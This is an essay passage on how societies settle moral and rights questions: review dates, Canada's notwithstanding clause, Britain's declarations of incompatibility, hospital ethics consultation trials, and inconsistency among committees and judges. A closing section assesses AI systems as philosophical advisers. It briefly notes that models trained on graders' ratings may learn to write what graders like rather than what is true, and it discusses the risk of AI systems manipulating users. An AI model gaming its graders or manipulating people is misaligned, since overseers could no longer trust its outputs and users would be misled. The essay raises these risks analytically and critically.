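Some invented figures illustrate how much a review date can reduce expected harm. Suppose a rule has a 30% chance of being wrong, and a wrong rule does 10 units of harm a year. Over forty years without review, the expected harm is 0.3 × 10 × 40, or 120 units. Suppose instead that Parliament reviews the rule every seven years, removing a wrong rule half the time and always keeping a sound one. The expected harm over the first seven years is still 21 units. The first review lowers the chance that a wrong rule is in force to 15%, so the expected harm over the next seven years is 10.5 units. Each later review halves that chance again, which brings the expected harm over the forty years to about 41 units.

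About half of that loss comes before the first review, so an earlier review would help if the reviewers could learn enough by then. The calculation also assumes that the harm builds up evenly and stops when the rule changes. If a wrong rule did all its harm in the first year, the reviews would prevent none of it.

The figure of 41 also assumes that reviewers never overturn a sound rule, as real ones sometimes would.

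| Chance that a review overturns a sound rule | Expected loss over forty years |
|---|---|
| 0% | 41 |
| 10% | 82 |
| 21.4% | 120, the same as with no reviews |
| 50% | 186 |

Reviews also don't help if the reviewers are no better than the people who made the rule. Suppose they decide the question afresh each time and are wrong 30% of the time. They will replace a wrong rule 70% of the time and a sound one 30% of the time, so the chance that the rule in force is wrong stays at 30%, and the expected loss is again 120. They will also change the rule at 42% of reviews, and everyone will have to adapt for no benefit.

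A review date is easiest to defend when a rule rests on forecasts, because later reviewers can see what happened and so often know more than the rule's makers did. Nobody can measure whether they will also be better judges of the moral question.

### Canada's notwithstanding clause

When the U.S. Supreme Court rules that a law violates the Constitution, the ruling stands until the court overrules itself or the country amends the Constitution. Under weak-form review, judges still examine whether laws respect rights, but the legislature can lawfully have the last word.

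Canadian judges can strike down laws that violate the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, but section 33 of the Charter, the notwithstanding clause, lets a legislature prevent this. According to Department of Justice Canada's *Section 33*, the procedure works as follows:

1. The federal Parliament or a provincial legislature declares in a law that the law operates "notwithstanding" some or all of the rights in section 2 and sections 7 to 15. These include freedom of religion, freedom of expression and equality, but not the right to vote or language rights.
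2. The legislature doesn't have to say which parts of the law might violate those rights, or justify the override.
3. While the declaration lasts, judges cannot strike the law down for violating those rights.
4. The declaration expires after five years, and the legislature may then re-enact it for up to five more.

A legislature can use the clause before any court has ruled on a law, or to revive a law that a court has struck down, and it can renew the override as often as it likes (Centre for Constitutional Studies, 2019). Canadian legislatures must face an election at least every five years, so voters can normally replace the people who passed an override before it comes up for renewal.

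The expiry date has sometimes mattered. In December 1988 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled against Quebec's restrictions on shop signs in languages other than French. Quebec responded with a new law protected by an override (Library of Parliament 2018). In 1993, before the override expired, the province began to allow other languages on signs as long as French was predominant.

The legal magazine LawNow reports that Saskatchewan used the override clause in the 1980s to protect a law ordering strikers back to work, after a lower court had found a violation of freedom of association. In 1987 the Supreme Court held that there was no violation, so the override had been unnecessary. But the court took a different view in another Saskatchewan case in 2015, so the province would need the override for such a law today.

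### Quebec's Bill 21

Bill 21, a 2019 Quebec law, bars teachers and some other public employees from wearing religious symbols at work. The province protected it with an override before any court had considered it, and has renewed the override once, according to CBA National's *Supreme Court upholds Quebec’s secularism law* (2026).

In *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)*, decided on 27 November 2026, the Supreme Court of Canada upheld almost all of the law. Six of the seven judges held that Quebec had used the override validly. Chief Justice Richard Wagner wrote that an override requires neither an earlier court decision nor any substantive justification. By four votes to three, the judges rejected an argument that the Charter's separate guarantee of equality between men and women could invalidate the law. All seven agreed that Quebec cannot apply its ban on face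 coverings to members of its legislature, because the override does not cover democratic rights.

The judges left it unclear whether a court may declare that a law violates Charter rights while an override keeps the law in force. Mach (2026) reports in *SCC's Bill 21 ruling offers new tool to challenge notwithstanding clause uses* that four of the seven thought it may, but a different majority decided against issuing a declaration about Bill 21. Three of the four would have issued one, and the fourth, Sheilah Martin, would have joined them if she had not thought the law invalid anyway. The other three thought such declarations impermissible. The invented tube-feeding case had the same pattern, with one majority for the principle and another against the result.

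In *Supreme Confusion, Notwithstanding*, Hartery (2026) doubts that the four judges' view is binding, because Martin did not need to decide the point. Nine judges will hear a Saskatchewan case on the same question in March 2027. Martin has since left the court, so three of the nine will not yet have given a view. If the other six keep their views, the side that persuades two of those three will win.

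A declaration would leave Bill 21 in force. Justice Andromache Karakatsanis argued that citizens would still learn from it how their representatives had overridden rights, which might affect how they vote. That could help if the judges' opinion led voters to reconsider the law, but Bill 21 has been popular in Quebec, and the people it restricts are a minority. A Muslim student who gives up on teaching because she won't remove her headscarf will have spent years in another career by the time the override next expires, in 2029.

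### Britain's declaration of incompatibility

British judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, they first try to read a law in a way that is compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. If they can't, a higher court may make a declaration of incompatibility, which notifies Parliament of the conflict but leaves the law in force. The declaration does not bind the parties, so someone can persuade the court that a law violates their rights and still lose the case. A minister can then amend the law by a fast-track procedure called a remedial order, Parliament can pass ordinary legislation, or both can leave the law as it is.

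In December 2004, for example, the House of Lords made a declaration against a law that let the government lock up foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial. Several of the men were still held until Parliament replaced the law in March 2005, and by then some had spent more than three years in detention.

The Ministry of Justice's *Responding to human rights judgments* (2025) lists what had become of all 63 declarations made by July 2025.

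| Outcome | Declarations |
|---|---|
| A higher court overturned the declaration | 13 |
| Parliament had already amended the law | 5 |
| The government made a remedial order | 11 |
| Other legislation dealt with the problem | 16 |
| Various other measures dealt with it | 1 |
| Still open to appeal | 4 |
| The government has proposed a remedial order | 6 |
| The government is considering its response | 7 |

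The first 13 are ordinary appeals and do not show courts overruling themselves. Another five concerned laws that Parliament had already amended, and four are still open to appeal, which leaves 41. The ministry counts 28 of these as fully addressed and 13 as unfinished. The case closest to a refusal concerned prisoners' right to vote. A court made the declaration in 2007, and the ministry now treats the matter as settled, although Parliament never repealed the general ban.

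Ministers may have complied because the judges persuaded them, or because they expected to lose at the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments Britain is legally obliged to carry out. Either way, a court can get laws changed without having the final say, though the table doesn't show whether the new laws were morally better.

### Waldron's case against strong review

Waldron (2006), in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, argues that judges should not have the last word on rights in a healthy democracy. The target is strong review, in which courts can refuse to apply a law that violates rights and the legislature cannot overrule them. Waldron assumes that both the legislature and the courts work reasonably well, and that most people care about rights but disagree in good faith about what they require. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

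1. A society has to settle some disagreements about rights in order to act, so it needs a procedure for settling them.
2. The procedure should tend to reach right answers, and it should treat citizens fairly.
3. There is no clear reason to think that courts reach right answers about rights more often than legislatures do.
4. Decision by an elected legislature treats citizens as equals much better than decision by a court does.
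5. So the legislature should have the last word.

For the third premise, Waldron points out that Britain's Parliament seriously debated abortion, homosexuality and hanging in the 1960s and reached liberal results without judges. American courts, by contrast, struck down about 170 labour laws between 1880 and 1935. He also thinks that texts and precedents distract judges from the moral question.

For the fourth, Waldron imagines a citizen on the losing side of a decision who asks why these particular people should decide for her, and why the votes of those who agreed with her did not count for more. Legislators can answer that she had an equal vote in choosing them, and that majority voting gives each of them equal weight. Supreme Court justices also decide by majority, but they represent nobody. If someone uses the jury theorem to defend majority voting among justices, Waldron replies that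 the same defence applies to a much larger legislature. This reply is weaker than it seems because party members usually vote together, so five hundred legislators may amount to only two or three independent opinions.

Waldron has more sympathy for weak-form review. Legislators may not foresee how a law will affect somebody's rights, so it helps if citizens can raise the problem in court. But Waldron dislikes Canada's version because it makes a legislature look as if it were setting rights aside, when it usually disagrees with the judges about what those rights mean. In 2006 Waldron classed Canada as having strong review because its legislatures so rarely used the notwithstanding clause. Mach reports that they have used it much more since 2018, for example to stop education workers from striking and to restrict gender-affirming care for young people.

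### Replies to Waldron

Raz thinks that only outcomes matter, and a society should entrust rights to whichever body is likely to enforce them best. The legal scholar Aileen Kavanagh adds that people can compare courts and legislatures without first agreeing on what rights anyone has, by looking at what influences each body's decisions. For instance, legislators have a personal stake in the boundaries of their constituencies, and judges usually don't. Waldron answers that judges have failings too, and cites the U.S. Supreme Court's refusal to protect Japanese Americans from internment during the Second World War. This is a good answer to the claim that courts are always better, but Kavanagh's method could still favour them on particular questions.

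*In Defense of Judicial Review* argues that better outcomes might justify a less fair procedure, but Hutchinson (2008) doubts that there are reliable grounds for calling any decision about rights correct. If there are none, nobody can show that either body decides better, and the two can be compared only on the fairness of their procedures.

Fallon (2008) argues in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review* that judicial review is justified even if courts are no better than legislatures at identifying rights. American federal juries must be unanimous to convict, even though a simple majority would make fewer mistakes overall, because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. Fallon thinks violating a right is likewise often worse than overprotecting it, so both the legislature and the courts should be able to block a law that might violate one.

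Suppose a legislature and a court each judge a proposed law correctly with probability 0.6, independently of each other. If the legislature decides alone, it passes 40% of the laws that violate rights and rejects 40% of the harmless ones. If the court can also veto laws, only 16% of the laws that violate rights pass, but 64% of the harmless ones fail. With equal numbers of each kind of law, the overall error rate is still 40%, because the court's veto stops as many additional harmless laws as laws that violate rights.

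A coin toss would also stop half of the violations that a legislature let through, so Fallon's case for a second veto depends on two assumptions. The first is that losing a harmless law matters less than violating a right. The second is that courts notice some violations that legislators miss, which is plausible because judges often consider a law after it has had effects that nobody foresaw. Fallon thinks both probably hold in most Western democracies but does not try to prove it.

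Fallon concedes that courts should hold back when there are fundamental rights on both sides, because protecting one too much means protecting the other too little. In Nancy Cruzan's case, for example, stopping her feeding might have violated her right to life, and continuing it might have violated her right to refuse treatment. Letting one more body veto stopping would have protected her rights only if wrongly stopping was worse than wrongly continuing, and Rehnquist and Brennan disagreed about whether it was.

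## Hospital ethics committees and the problem of measuring success

Few disagreements like the one over Nancy Cruzan's feeding reach a court. In an American hospital, the staff or the family can usually ask instead for an ethics consultation, advice from the hospital's ethics committee or ethicist on the care of a particular patient. Hospitals expect evidence that a new drug works before they use it. Researchers have looked for similar evidence about ethics consultation, but they first had to decide what would count as success.

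### From request to written note

Suppose a woman has spent nine days on a ventilator after a severe stroke. Her doctors think she will never wake up, her son wants them to continue, and a nurse asks for a consultation. An ethicist might then follow the procedure from a trial in San Francisco, which the registry entry at Syfrah (2009) sets out roughly as follows:

1. The ethicist meets the patient, or whoever speaks for her, and assesses whether she can make her own decisions.
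2. The ethicist describes the ethical problem in terms that everyone involved can understand.
3. The ethicist recommends next steps, and helps people either act on an agreement or deal with their disagreement.
4. The ethicist writes a note in the patient's medical record, giving the issues, the options considered, the reasons for and against them, the outcome and the plan.
5. The ethicist returns later to offer support and adds a second note.

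A committee may discuss the case in a similar order. In the University of Oslo's *CME model*, the members define the ethical problem and establish the facts before discussing values, laws and possible solutions.

An ethics consultation need not end in a recommendation about, for example, whether to switch off a ventilator. In *Is there a need for a clear advice?* (2021), Schmitz, Groß and Pauli examined 243 consultations at a German university hospital. The ethicists there mainly helped the people involved to reach their own decision, and only some of the consultations ended in a recommendation.

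Even a clear recommendation is usually not binding, so the woman's doctor can read the note and carry on as before. *The Wide Variability in Ethics Consult Mandates* reports that 18 of 36 leading American teaching hospitals required a consultation in certain situations, such as when a family requested treatment that might be inappropriate. But a doctor who has to ask for advice doesn't have to take it, and ethicists depend heavily on doctors' goodwill. One ethicist in Relias Media's *Do Clinicians Follow Ethics Recommendations?* considered taking a concern to the chief medical officer, but worried that the doctor in the case would stop asking for consultations.

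### Texas, where treatment can stop

Texas gives hospital committees much more power. Under the Texas Advance Directives Act of 1999, a doctor may refuse to continue life-sustaining treatment that the family wants, and an ethics or medical committee then reviews the refusal. If the committee agrees that the treatment is inappropriate, the hospital must help look for another hospital that will provide it. If nobody finds one within a fixed period, the doctor may stop the treatment. The committee's agreement gives the doctor legal protection but does not order anyone to stop.

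By 2023 virtually everyone involved in end-of-life decisions was frustrated with the Act, according to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2023). Doctors, hospitals and other groups spent hundreds of hours negotiating an amendment to it, the Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to advance directives, do-not-resuscitate orders*.

| | Before the amendment | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
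| Notice of the committee's meeting | At least 48 hours | At least 7 days |
| Treatment after the committee's decision | 10 days | 25 days |
| Patients covered | Included patients who could speak for themselves | Only patients who are incompetent or cannot communicate |

A hospital could once stop treatment about 12 days after notifying the family, if the committee met as early as the law allowed and decided the same day. The minimum is now about 32 days. The 25-day period also starts later if another hospital is more likely to accept the patient after a minor operation, such as inserting a breathing tube through the neck.

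The best-known legal challenge to the Act concerned Tinslee Lewis, a baby with severe heart and lung disease. In 2019 a Fort Worth hospital's committee agreed with her doctors that treatment should stop, and her mother sued. She argued that the Act's procedure denied Tinslee due process, the fair hearing the U.S. Constitution requires before the state takes someone's life. In 2020 a state appeals court found that the mother would probably win, and blocked the hospital from stopping treatment before a trial. Tinslee went home in 2022.

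Critics object that the hospital's own committee settles disputes between the hospital's doctor and the family. They also thought that two days gave a family too little time to find a lawyer or a second medical opinion. Judges may extend the treatment period only if there is a reasonable expectation that a willing doctor or hospital will be found in the extra time, not just because they think the committee was wrong. Defenders of the Act reply that a private hospital is not the state, and that doctors should not have to keep inflicting treatment that they believe only causes pain.

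The amendment largely deals with the complaint about notice, and lets the family bring a lawyer to the meeting. But the hospital still chooses the committee, and judges still cannot review its decision on the merits. The family is entitled to learn only each member's first name, last initial and title, which makes a conflict of interest hard to discover. Pinochet's lawyers might never have found Lord Hoffmann's tie to Amnesty International if they had known so little about him.

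Another objection is that the committees are not making medical judgments. *Surrogate Wars* quotes a spokesperson for Texas Right to Life, an anti-abortion group, who called the decisions "value judgments on whether someone else's life is worth living". The amended Act forbids committees from judging a patient's quality of life, but it lists five considerations that do not count as doing so. One is whether the treatment will cause lasting physical pain that its benefit does not outweigh. If the benefit is staying alive, it is hard to see how a committee could weigh it against the pain without considering what the patient's life would be like.

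The Texas Health and Safety Code's *Reporting Requirements Regarding Ethics or Medical Committee Processes* now requires hospitals to report these cases to the state, with details such as how long the patient had been in hospital and whether the committee met. Texas Health and Human Services' *Medical Ethics Committee Reporting* (2025) records that no reports arrived in the last four months of 2023. Hospitals had 180 days to report each case, so none was overdue, and the lack of reports shows little about how often they used the procedure.

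### The Schneiderman trial

In 2003 Lawrence Schneiderman and colleagues published a trial of ethics consultation in *JAMA*. Nurses in intensive-care units at seven American hospitals identified patients whose treatment had led, or was about to lead, to a conflict over values. In a typical conflict, the family wanted to continue aggressive treatment and the doctors wanted to make the patient comfortable. The researchers randomly assigned 278 patients to be offered ethics consultation and 273 to receive usual care. They predicted that consultation would shorten the treatment of patients who died, without causing more deaths.

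Relias Media's *Benefits of Ethics Consultation When Life-Sustaining Treatments are Unlikely to be Beneficial* gives these averages for the patients who died in hospital:

| | Offered consultation | Usual care | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days in hospital | 8.66 | 11.62 | 2.95 |
| Days in intensive care | 6.42 | 7.86 | 1.44 |
| Days on a ventilator | 6.52 | 8.22 | 1.70 |
| Days of artificial nutrition or hydration | 7.36 | 8.38 | 1.03 |

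All the differences except the last were statistically significant. In interviews, 87% of the doctors, nurses and patients or their representatives agreed that consultation had helped, according to the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, the federal agency that supported the trial.

In the consultation group, 67 patients had no consultation, while 77 patients in the other group had one. The researchers still analysed everyone in their original group, which kept the benefit of random assignment. Such mixing usually makes an effect look smaller, so the averages may understate the difference consultation made.

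The death rates were 63% in the consultation group and 57.8% in the other, a difference that was not statistically significant. The agency thought this result should ease fears that consultation was a pretext for "pulling the plug". But the trial was too small to provide much reassurance, because by a standard calculation its results are compatible with anything from about 3 percentage points fewer deaths with consultation to about 13 points more. Uday Nanavaty, a critical-care doctor who reviewed the trial for Relias Media, also thought it might have been too small to detect a real increase.

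### Counting only the patients who died

Schneiderman's team counted days of treatment only in patients who died, because it wanted to measure treatment that had probably done no good. An avoidable death can therefore make consultation look beneficial. Suppose five patients in each group die after twelve days, with or without advice. In the consultation group, an ethicist also persuades the family of a sixth patient to stop her ventilator on the third day, and she dies that day, although she would have recovered with treatment. The average for that group is now (5 × 12 + 3)/6, or 10.5 days, instead of 12. Consultation appears to have spared each dying patient a day and a half of useless treatment, but the average fell only because the sixth patient died.

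There is no evidence that this happened in the trial, but the averages cannot rule it out. Random assignment made the two groups similar overall at the start, but it did not guarantee that the patients who died in one group would resemble those who died in the other. Comparing the stays of all 551 patients would avoid the problem, though it would mix treatment that saved people with treatment that did not.

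Doctors also learn only in hindsight that treatment did not save a patient. If a ventilator gives each of three patients a one-in-three chance of survival, and one survives, the doctors were not foolish to try it on the other two.

If consultation did shorten the stays of people who were certain to die, that would be good for a patient who dreaded dying attached to a machine, but bad for one trying to stay alive until her daughter arrived. Nanavaty recalls the mother of a dying young woman asking, "What is the hurry to withdraw care?" An ethicist who pressed every family to stop treatment could reduce hospital days just as much as one who found out what each patient wanted.

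### Asking people whether it helped

The 87% figure does not show that the advice was right either. People may find a consultation helpful because the ethicist listened to them, explained the options clearly or took their side. Those are often real benefits, but a consultation can provide all of them and still produce a bad recommendation. The patients who died could not say afterwards whether the decision had been right for them.

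An ethicist can even earn good ratings by giving the wrong advice. In a hospital survey reported in *Identifying disincentives to ethics consultation requests*, doctors gave consultations a median score of 71 out of 100 for effectiveness, and nurses gave them 61. Staff who did not want to call the ethicists again gave reasons such as the varying quality of the advice and disagreement with the recommendations. An ethicist who wants high scores therefore has a reason to avoid giving doctors unwelcome advice.

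Such surveys may also miss the least satisfied people, because they cover only those who have recently used a consultation service. Kusterbeck (2025), in *Ethicists Can Counter Clinicians’ Perceptions of Consults as Unhelpful*, describes interviews with 113 clinicians, some of whom avoided ethics committees because they found them unhelpful.

### Sending the ethicist in early

In *Seeking to Reduce Nonbeneficial Treatment in the ICU* (2013), Andereck, McGaughey, Schneiderman and colleagues tested whether ethicists could do more good by starting before anyone had noticed a conflict. They took 384 patients who had spent at least five days in intensive care at a San Francisco hospital and randomly assigned them either to usual care or to an ethicist who looked for possible conflicts and tried to resolve them.

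Among the patients who died, the ethicist made no detectable difference. Both groups averaged 11 days in intensive care, and total stays averaged 23 days with the ethicist and 21 without. Time on a ventilator was also similar, and so was the cost per patient, at about $167,000 and $165,000. Patients and staff did not think the care was any better.

Perhaps consultation helps only when people already disagree. The earlier result could also have been partly due to luck or to counting only patients who died. The later trial doesn't show which explanation is right, because its patients, hospital and timing of consultations were all different.

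In the later trial, 32% of the patients with an ethicist died in hospital (56 of 174), compared with 25% of the others (52 of 210). As in 2003, the difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest increase in deaths. Even if consulting the ethicists did lead to more deaths, their advice was not necessarily bad. Some patients would rather die soon than survive for a few months on machines, and a good ethicist would help them to refuse treatment.

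### Giving several committees the same case

Researchers who cannot tell whether a committee's answer is right can still check whether other committees give the same one. Pedersen, Akre and Førde (2009), in *What is happening during case deliberations in clinical ethics committees?*, watched nine Norwegian hospital committees discuss the same written case. The committees' conclusions varied, apparently because members had different knowledge and experience and interpreted the case differently. American ethics consultants who were asked about seven hypothetical patients in a persistent vegetative state largely agreed on only one, a patient whose written instructions and family both favoured stopping treatment.

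Research ethics committees are easier to compare because they choose from a short list of possible decisions. In *Consistency in Research Ethics Committee decision-making*, Angell, Sutton and colleagues had three British committees independently review the same 18 applications. All three gave the same decision on 11. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.286, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. With so few applications, the researchers could not rule out a true value of zero.

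Ten of the eleven agreements were on a "provisional" decision, which means the researchers must change or explain something before they get a final answer. Two committees can both give a provisional decision and want quite different changes. Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, found many such differences when 15 English committees reviewed a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for urinary infections. Nine committees gave provisional decisions and six rejected the trial. Between them they raised 130 different points, but only eight of those points were raised by more than half of the committees.

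Some of these disagreements were clearly moral. Trace and Kolstoe also analysed a trial of blood transfusion practices in premature babies, which would enrol babies unless their parents opted out. Twelve committees reviewed it, and nine eventually approved it. The other three considered opt-out consent ethically invalid in this trial, and two of them thought it inappropriate for any randomised trial. If there is a right answer about whether opt-out consent was acceptable here, at least three committees were wrong, and nine were wrong if the minority was right.

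### Asylum judges

Researchers can measure inconsistency on a larger scale when judges decide hundreds of similar cases. American immigration judges decide whether to grant asylum to people who say they fear persecution. TRAC, a Syracuse University group that collects court records, found that over the six years to August 2025, one judge in San Francisco granted asylum in 4.8% of cases and another in 97.1%.

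In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag argued that the most important moment in many asylum cases is when a clerk randomly assigns the case to an official. They quoted the future Supreme Court justice Robert Jackson, who told Congress in 1940 that a judgment that depends on the judge's personality offends our sense of justice. *Refugee Roulette* also showed that the chance of winning depended strongly on the judge's gender and previous career.

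If judges receive similar cases, the gap between their grant rates sets a minimum for their average error rate. Suppose the two San Francisco judges had decided the same large set of cases at their usual rates. They would have disagreed about at least 97.1% − 4.8%, or 92.3%, of them. If every case has one right answer, one of the judges is wrong in each disagreement, so their average error rate must be at least half of 92.3%, or about 46%. This doesn't show how the errors are divided between them, so the judge who granted nearly everything might have been almost always right or almost always wrong.

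But the judges may not have received similar cases. TRAC warns that a judge in one city may deny more claims than a judge in another simply because the first judge's court receives fewer valid claims. Judges in the same building may also hear different kinds of cases or serve in different years. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that Philadelphia's immigration court denied asylum to about 82% of applicants without a lawyer and 57% of those with one. A judge who heard more people without lawyers would probably look harsher than a colleague who applied the same standards.

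The calculation also fails if some cases have more than one acceptable answer, as the Supreme Court thought was true of Brian Gall's sentence. Angell and colleagues similarly note that inconsistency in ethics committees' decisions may come from differences in moral judgment, which might be unavoidable or even desirable, or from carelessness and conflicts of interest, which committees should reduce.

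### What agreement leaves open

The simplest way to make asylum judges more consistent would be to give them quotas. If every judge had to grant 40% of claims, their grant rates would be identical, even if some judges granted the wrong claims. *Refugee Roulette* rejected quotas and recommended better training and stronger, more independent appeals. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*, immigration law scholar Stephen Legomsky warned against drastic remedies and concluded that people sometimes have to live with unequal justice.

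Judges can also agree more often because they refuse nearly everyone. The national asylum grant rate fell from 38.2% in August 2024 to 19.2% a year later, according to TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025). The White House has since put it at 7%, though The Asylumist's *Rumors of Asylum's Death Have Been Greatly Somewhat Slightly Exaggerated* (2026) cautions that the numbers give an incomplete picture. Two judges who decided claims by separate lotteries would agree about half the time if each granted 50% of them, and 87% of the time if each granted 7%.

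Ethics consultants, like the members of a hand-picked commission, may agree because they share a background. *Bioethicists Today* (2024) reports a survey of 824 American bioethicists whose views differed from the public's in important ways. Penn LDI, a health policy institute, says that the field is less diverse than the American population.

A hospital could learn more by giving its committee the same case twice, a year apart, with the names and unimportant details changed. Two committees may disagree because their members have different values, but this is a much less likely explanation when the same people change their answer. If they could not point to a new argument or fact that had changed their minds, the hospital would have good reason to suspect carelessness. Angell and colleagues used a similar disguise in Britain, giving each committee twelve applications that belonged to other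 committees, mixed in with its usual work and not labelled as part of the study.

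## What differs when the adviser is an AI system

An AI system is easier to test than an ethics committee. A hospital could put a case to an AI system a hundred times in an afternoon, changing one detail each time, whereas it would have to disguise the case and wait before giving it to its committee again. But other differences make it harder to decide whether to take an AI system's advice.

Philosophers already read AI-written work, sometimes without knowing it. Noichl (2026), in *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated*, ran a detection program on 11,954 papers published since 2021 and estimates that about 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance. Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026) adds that the figure varies with the detector and with how many false alarms the researcher will tolerate.

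In August 2026 the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article that Anthropic's model Claude had mostly written. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Goldstein explains that he supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments and corrected some errors. The article is therefore much better evidence of what a model can do under close supervision than of what it can do alone. Later that month the journal banned AI-authored content, according to Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*.

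Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, wrote in October that there were no well-documented cases of AI systems solving philosophical problems. Two days earlier, OpenAI had released 722 mathematics manuscripts with 337 results on open problems (Weinberg 2026, *Those OpenAI Math Results*). The comparison is not quite fair, because mathematicians can tell when someone has solved an open problem, while philosophers hardly ever agree that anyone has. It is therefore unclear what a well-documented case in philosophy would look like.

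### Who grades the work

Journal referees do much of the judging. Weinberg (2026), the editor of Daily Nous, reports in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* that AI-generated submissions have flooded some journals and that AI-written referee reports have also appeared. One AI system may therefore be assessing another's paper without the journal's editor knowing.

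The AI Philosophy Competition is a more open test. Its organisers invited essays written mainly by AI systems, each with a report on how the entrant produced it, and recruited philosophers such as David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves as judges. Entries closed on 31 October 2026, and the results are due at the end of January.

Judges' standards can also change while they are judging. Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, describes a three-year study of 16 philosophers who assessed anonymised answers to philosophical questions. As the philosophers came to recognise the models' formal competence, they defined more sharply what they would call genuinely philosophical thinking. They may have learned what the models lacked, or changed their definition to keep excluding the models.

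Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, tried to make the grading more systematic. They think it is easier to grade an argument than a conclusion, especially if the grader knows which arguments came before it. They collected 951 critiques of short philosophical texts, about half of them written by models, and rated each for such things as whether its claims were correct and whether it attacked something central. One text claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises:

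1. One of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One critique mistakenly objects that the first premise already contains an "ought", when that premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. The three raters gave it overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1. A better critique is that the "ought" is in the second premise, because saying that all her moral beliefs are true amounts to saying that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The raters gave this one 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, rated the first critique 0.9 for strength.

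More capable models generally agreed more closely with the human ratings, though the extra "thinking" some models do before answering usually didn't help. But 946 of the 1,458 ratings came from Cooper, so a high score largely means agreeing with one careful person. Cooper and colleagues also warn that a model could score well by noticing style, since the long critiques they wrote themselves were almost always strong.

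### The ladder

Bentham's Bulldog, in the July 2026 guest post that asked whether AI can do philosophy, puts current models above most undergraduates and below doctoral students. The post describes two plans for getting much further. One is an "escalating ladder":

1. Human philosophers grade AI systems on how well they reason, whatever conclusions they reach.
2. Developers use the grades to produce a system somewhat better at philosophy than the people who graded it.
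3. That system grades its successor, which grades the next one, and so on.

The plan assumes that graders at every level can recognise philosophy that is better than what they can produce. A commenter on the website of Forethought, the research organisation that published the post, found this "not at all obvious", and Leike had the same doubt in 2022. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that graders might lose this advantage at some level, but would find it surprising if a pattern that seems to hold in other fields stopped abruptly.

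Skill at recognising good philosophy can be lost even if each generation of graders usually passes it on. If each generation has a 95% chance of doing so, and otherwise passes on a taste for something that resembles good philosophy, the chance that the skill survives ten generations is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Later graders would mistake a failure at the fourth step for success, because they would have learned their standards from the graders before them. Developers also train models on graders' ratings, so a model can learn to write what graders like instead of what is true.

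Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several lines of AI systems and trusting them where they agree. Their agreement would be good evidence if their mistakes were independent, but copies of a model share its errors. Even different models may not be independent enough. In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt asked seven models to stand in for 277 professional philosophers, and found that the models' views on separate questions were much more tightly linked than the philosophers' were.

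### Shulman's plan

The other plan comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent systems, each with its own rules for forming beliefs. One might give intuitions a lot of weight, for example, and another might prefer simple theories even when they fit the data less closely. The developers would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, physical science and forecasting. They would then put moral questions to the systems that did best.

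Shulman's plan gives AI philosophers the track record that human ethicists lack, but it assumes that ways of reasoning that work on checkable questions also work on uncheckable ones. That is plausible up to a point, since someone who ignores awkward evidence about crime rates will probably also ignore awkward objections to their views on punishment.

Two AI systems can reason equally well from different starting points. Suppose they forecast elections and prove theorems with equal success, but one starts from the intuition that a pig's pain matters as much as a person's, and the other that it matters far less. We can't tell them apart by their scores on checkable questions. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that success in ethics may depend on starting with the right intuitions, but argues that superintelligent systems would at least lack some common human biases, such as failing to grasp the scale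 of a problem.

Someone in the comments on the post suggested fixing this by testing the systems on uncheckable questions whose answers people feel sure of. A reader replied that somebody would still need a method for deciding which answers are right, and that people should also ask whether a system's rules of reasoning seem plausible in themselves. The reply is sensible, but following it would require the human philosophical judgment that the plan was supposed to make less necessary.

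Another reader thought the whole approach underrated experience. People are confident that stars beyond the visible universe still exist because well-tested physics implies it, and this reader thinks ethics advances in the same way. If so, Shulman's plan looks better, since skill with evidence would carry over to ethics. But nobody has a similarly well-tested ethical theory that implies, for example, when a respirator may be switched off.

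Bentham's Bulldog personally estimates a chance of about 60% that people could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions, and argues that even if they can't, AI systems are likely to get closer than humans do. The comparison with humans probably matters more than the estimate to a minister, who has to choose between imperfect advisers.

### Carlsmith's human-like philosophy

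Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that AI systems, like people, will constantly have to extend concepts to new cases. He wants them to do this in ways that people would endorse on reflection, which he calls human-like philosophy. He avoids the word "correct" because some questions about how to extend a concept may have no objective answer. For instance, there may be no single right way to extend existing morality to medical experiments on pigs, but people can still care a great deal about how an AI system does it.

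Carlsmith's main example is manipulation. Direct brainwashing plainly counts, but it is much less clear whether emotional rhetoric does. An AI system might be able to predict that a user will answer yes to one wording of a question and no to another. It can't settle which wording is fair by asking the user, because it would have to word that question too. Carlsmith thinks it would be catastrophic if AI systems systematically manipulated people, so developers can't put off the philosophical question of what counts as manipulation.

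His main concern is still whether capable systems will be disposed to do human-like philosophy, which would be hard to find out. Researchers can eventually check a forecast about the safety of a new technology against what happens, and meanwhile they can grade similar forecasts, but they never get that kind of feedback in ethics.

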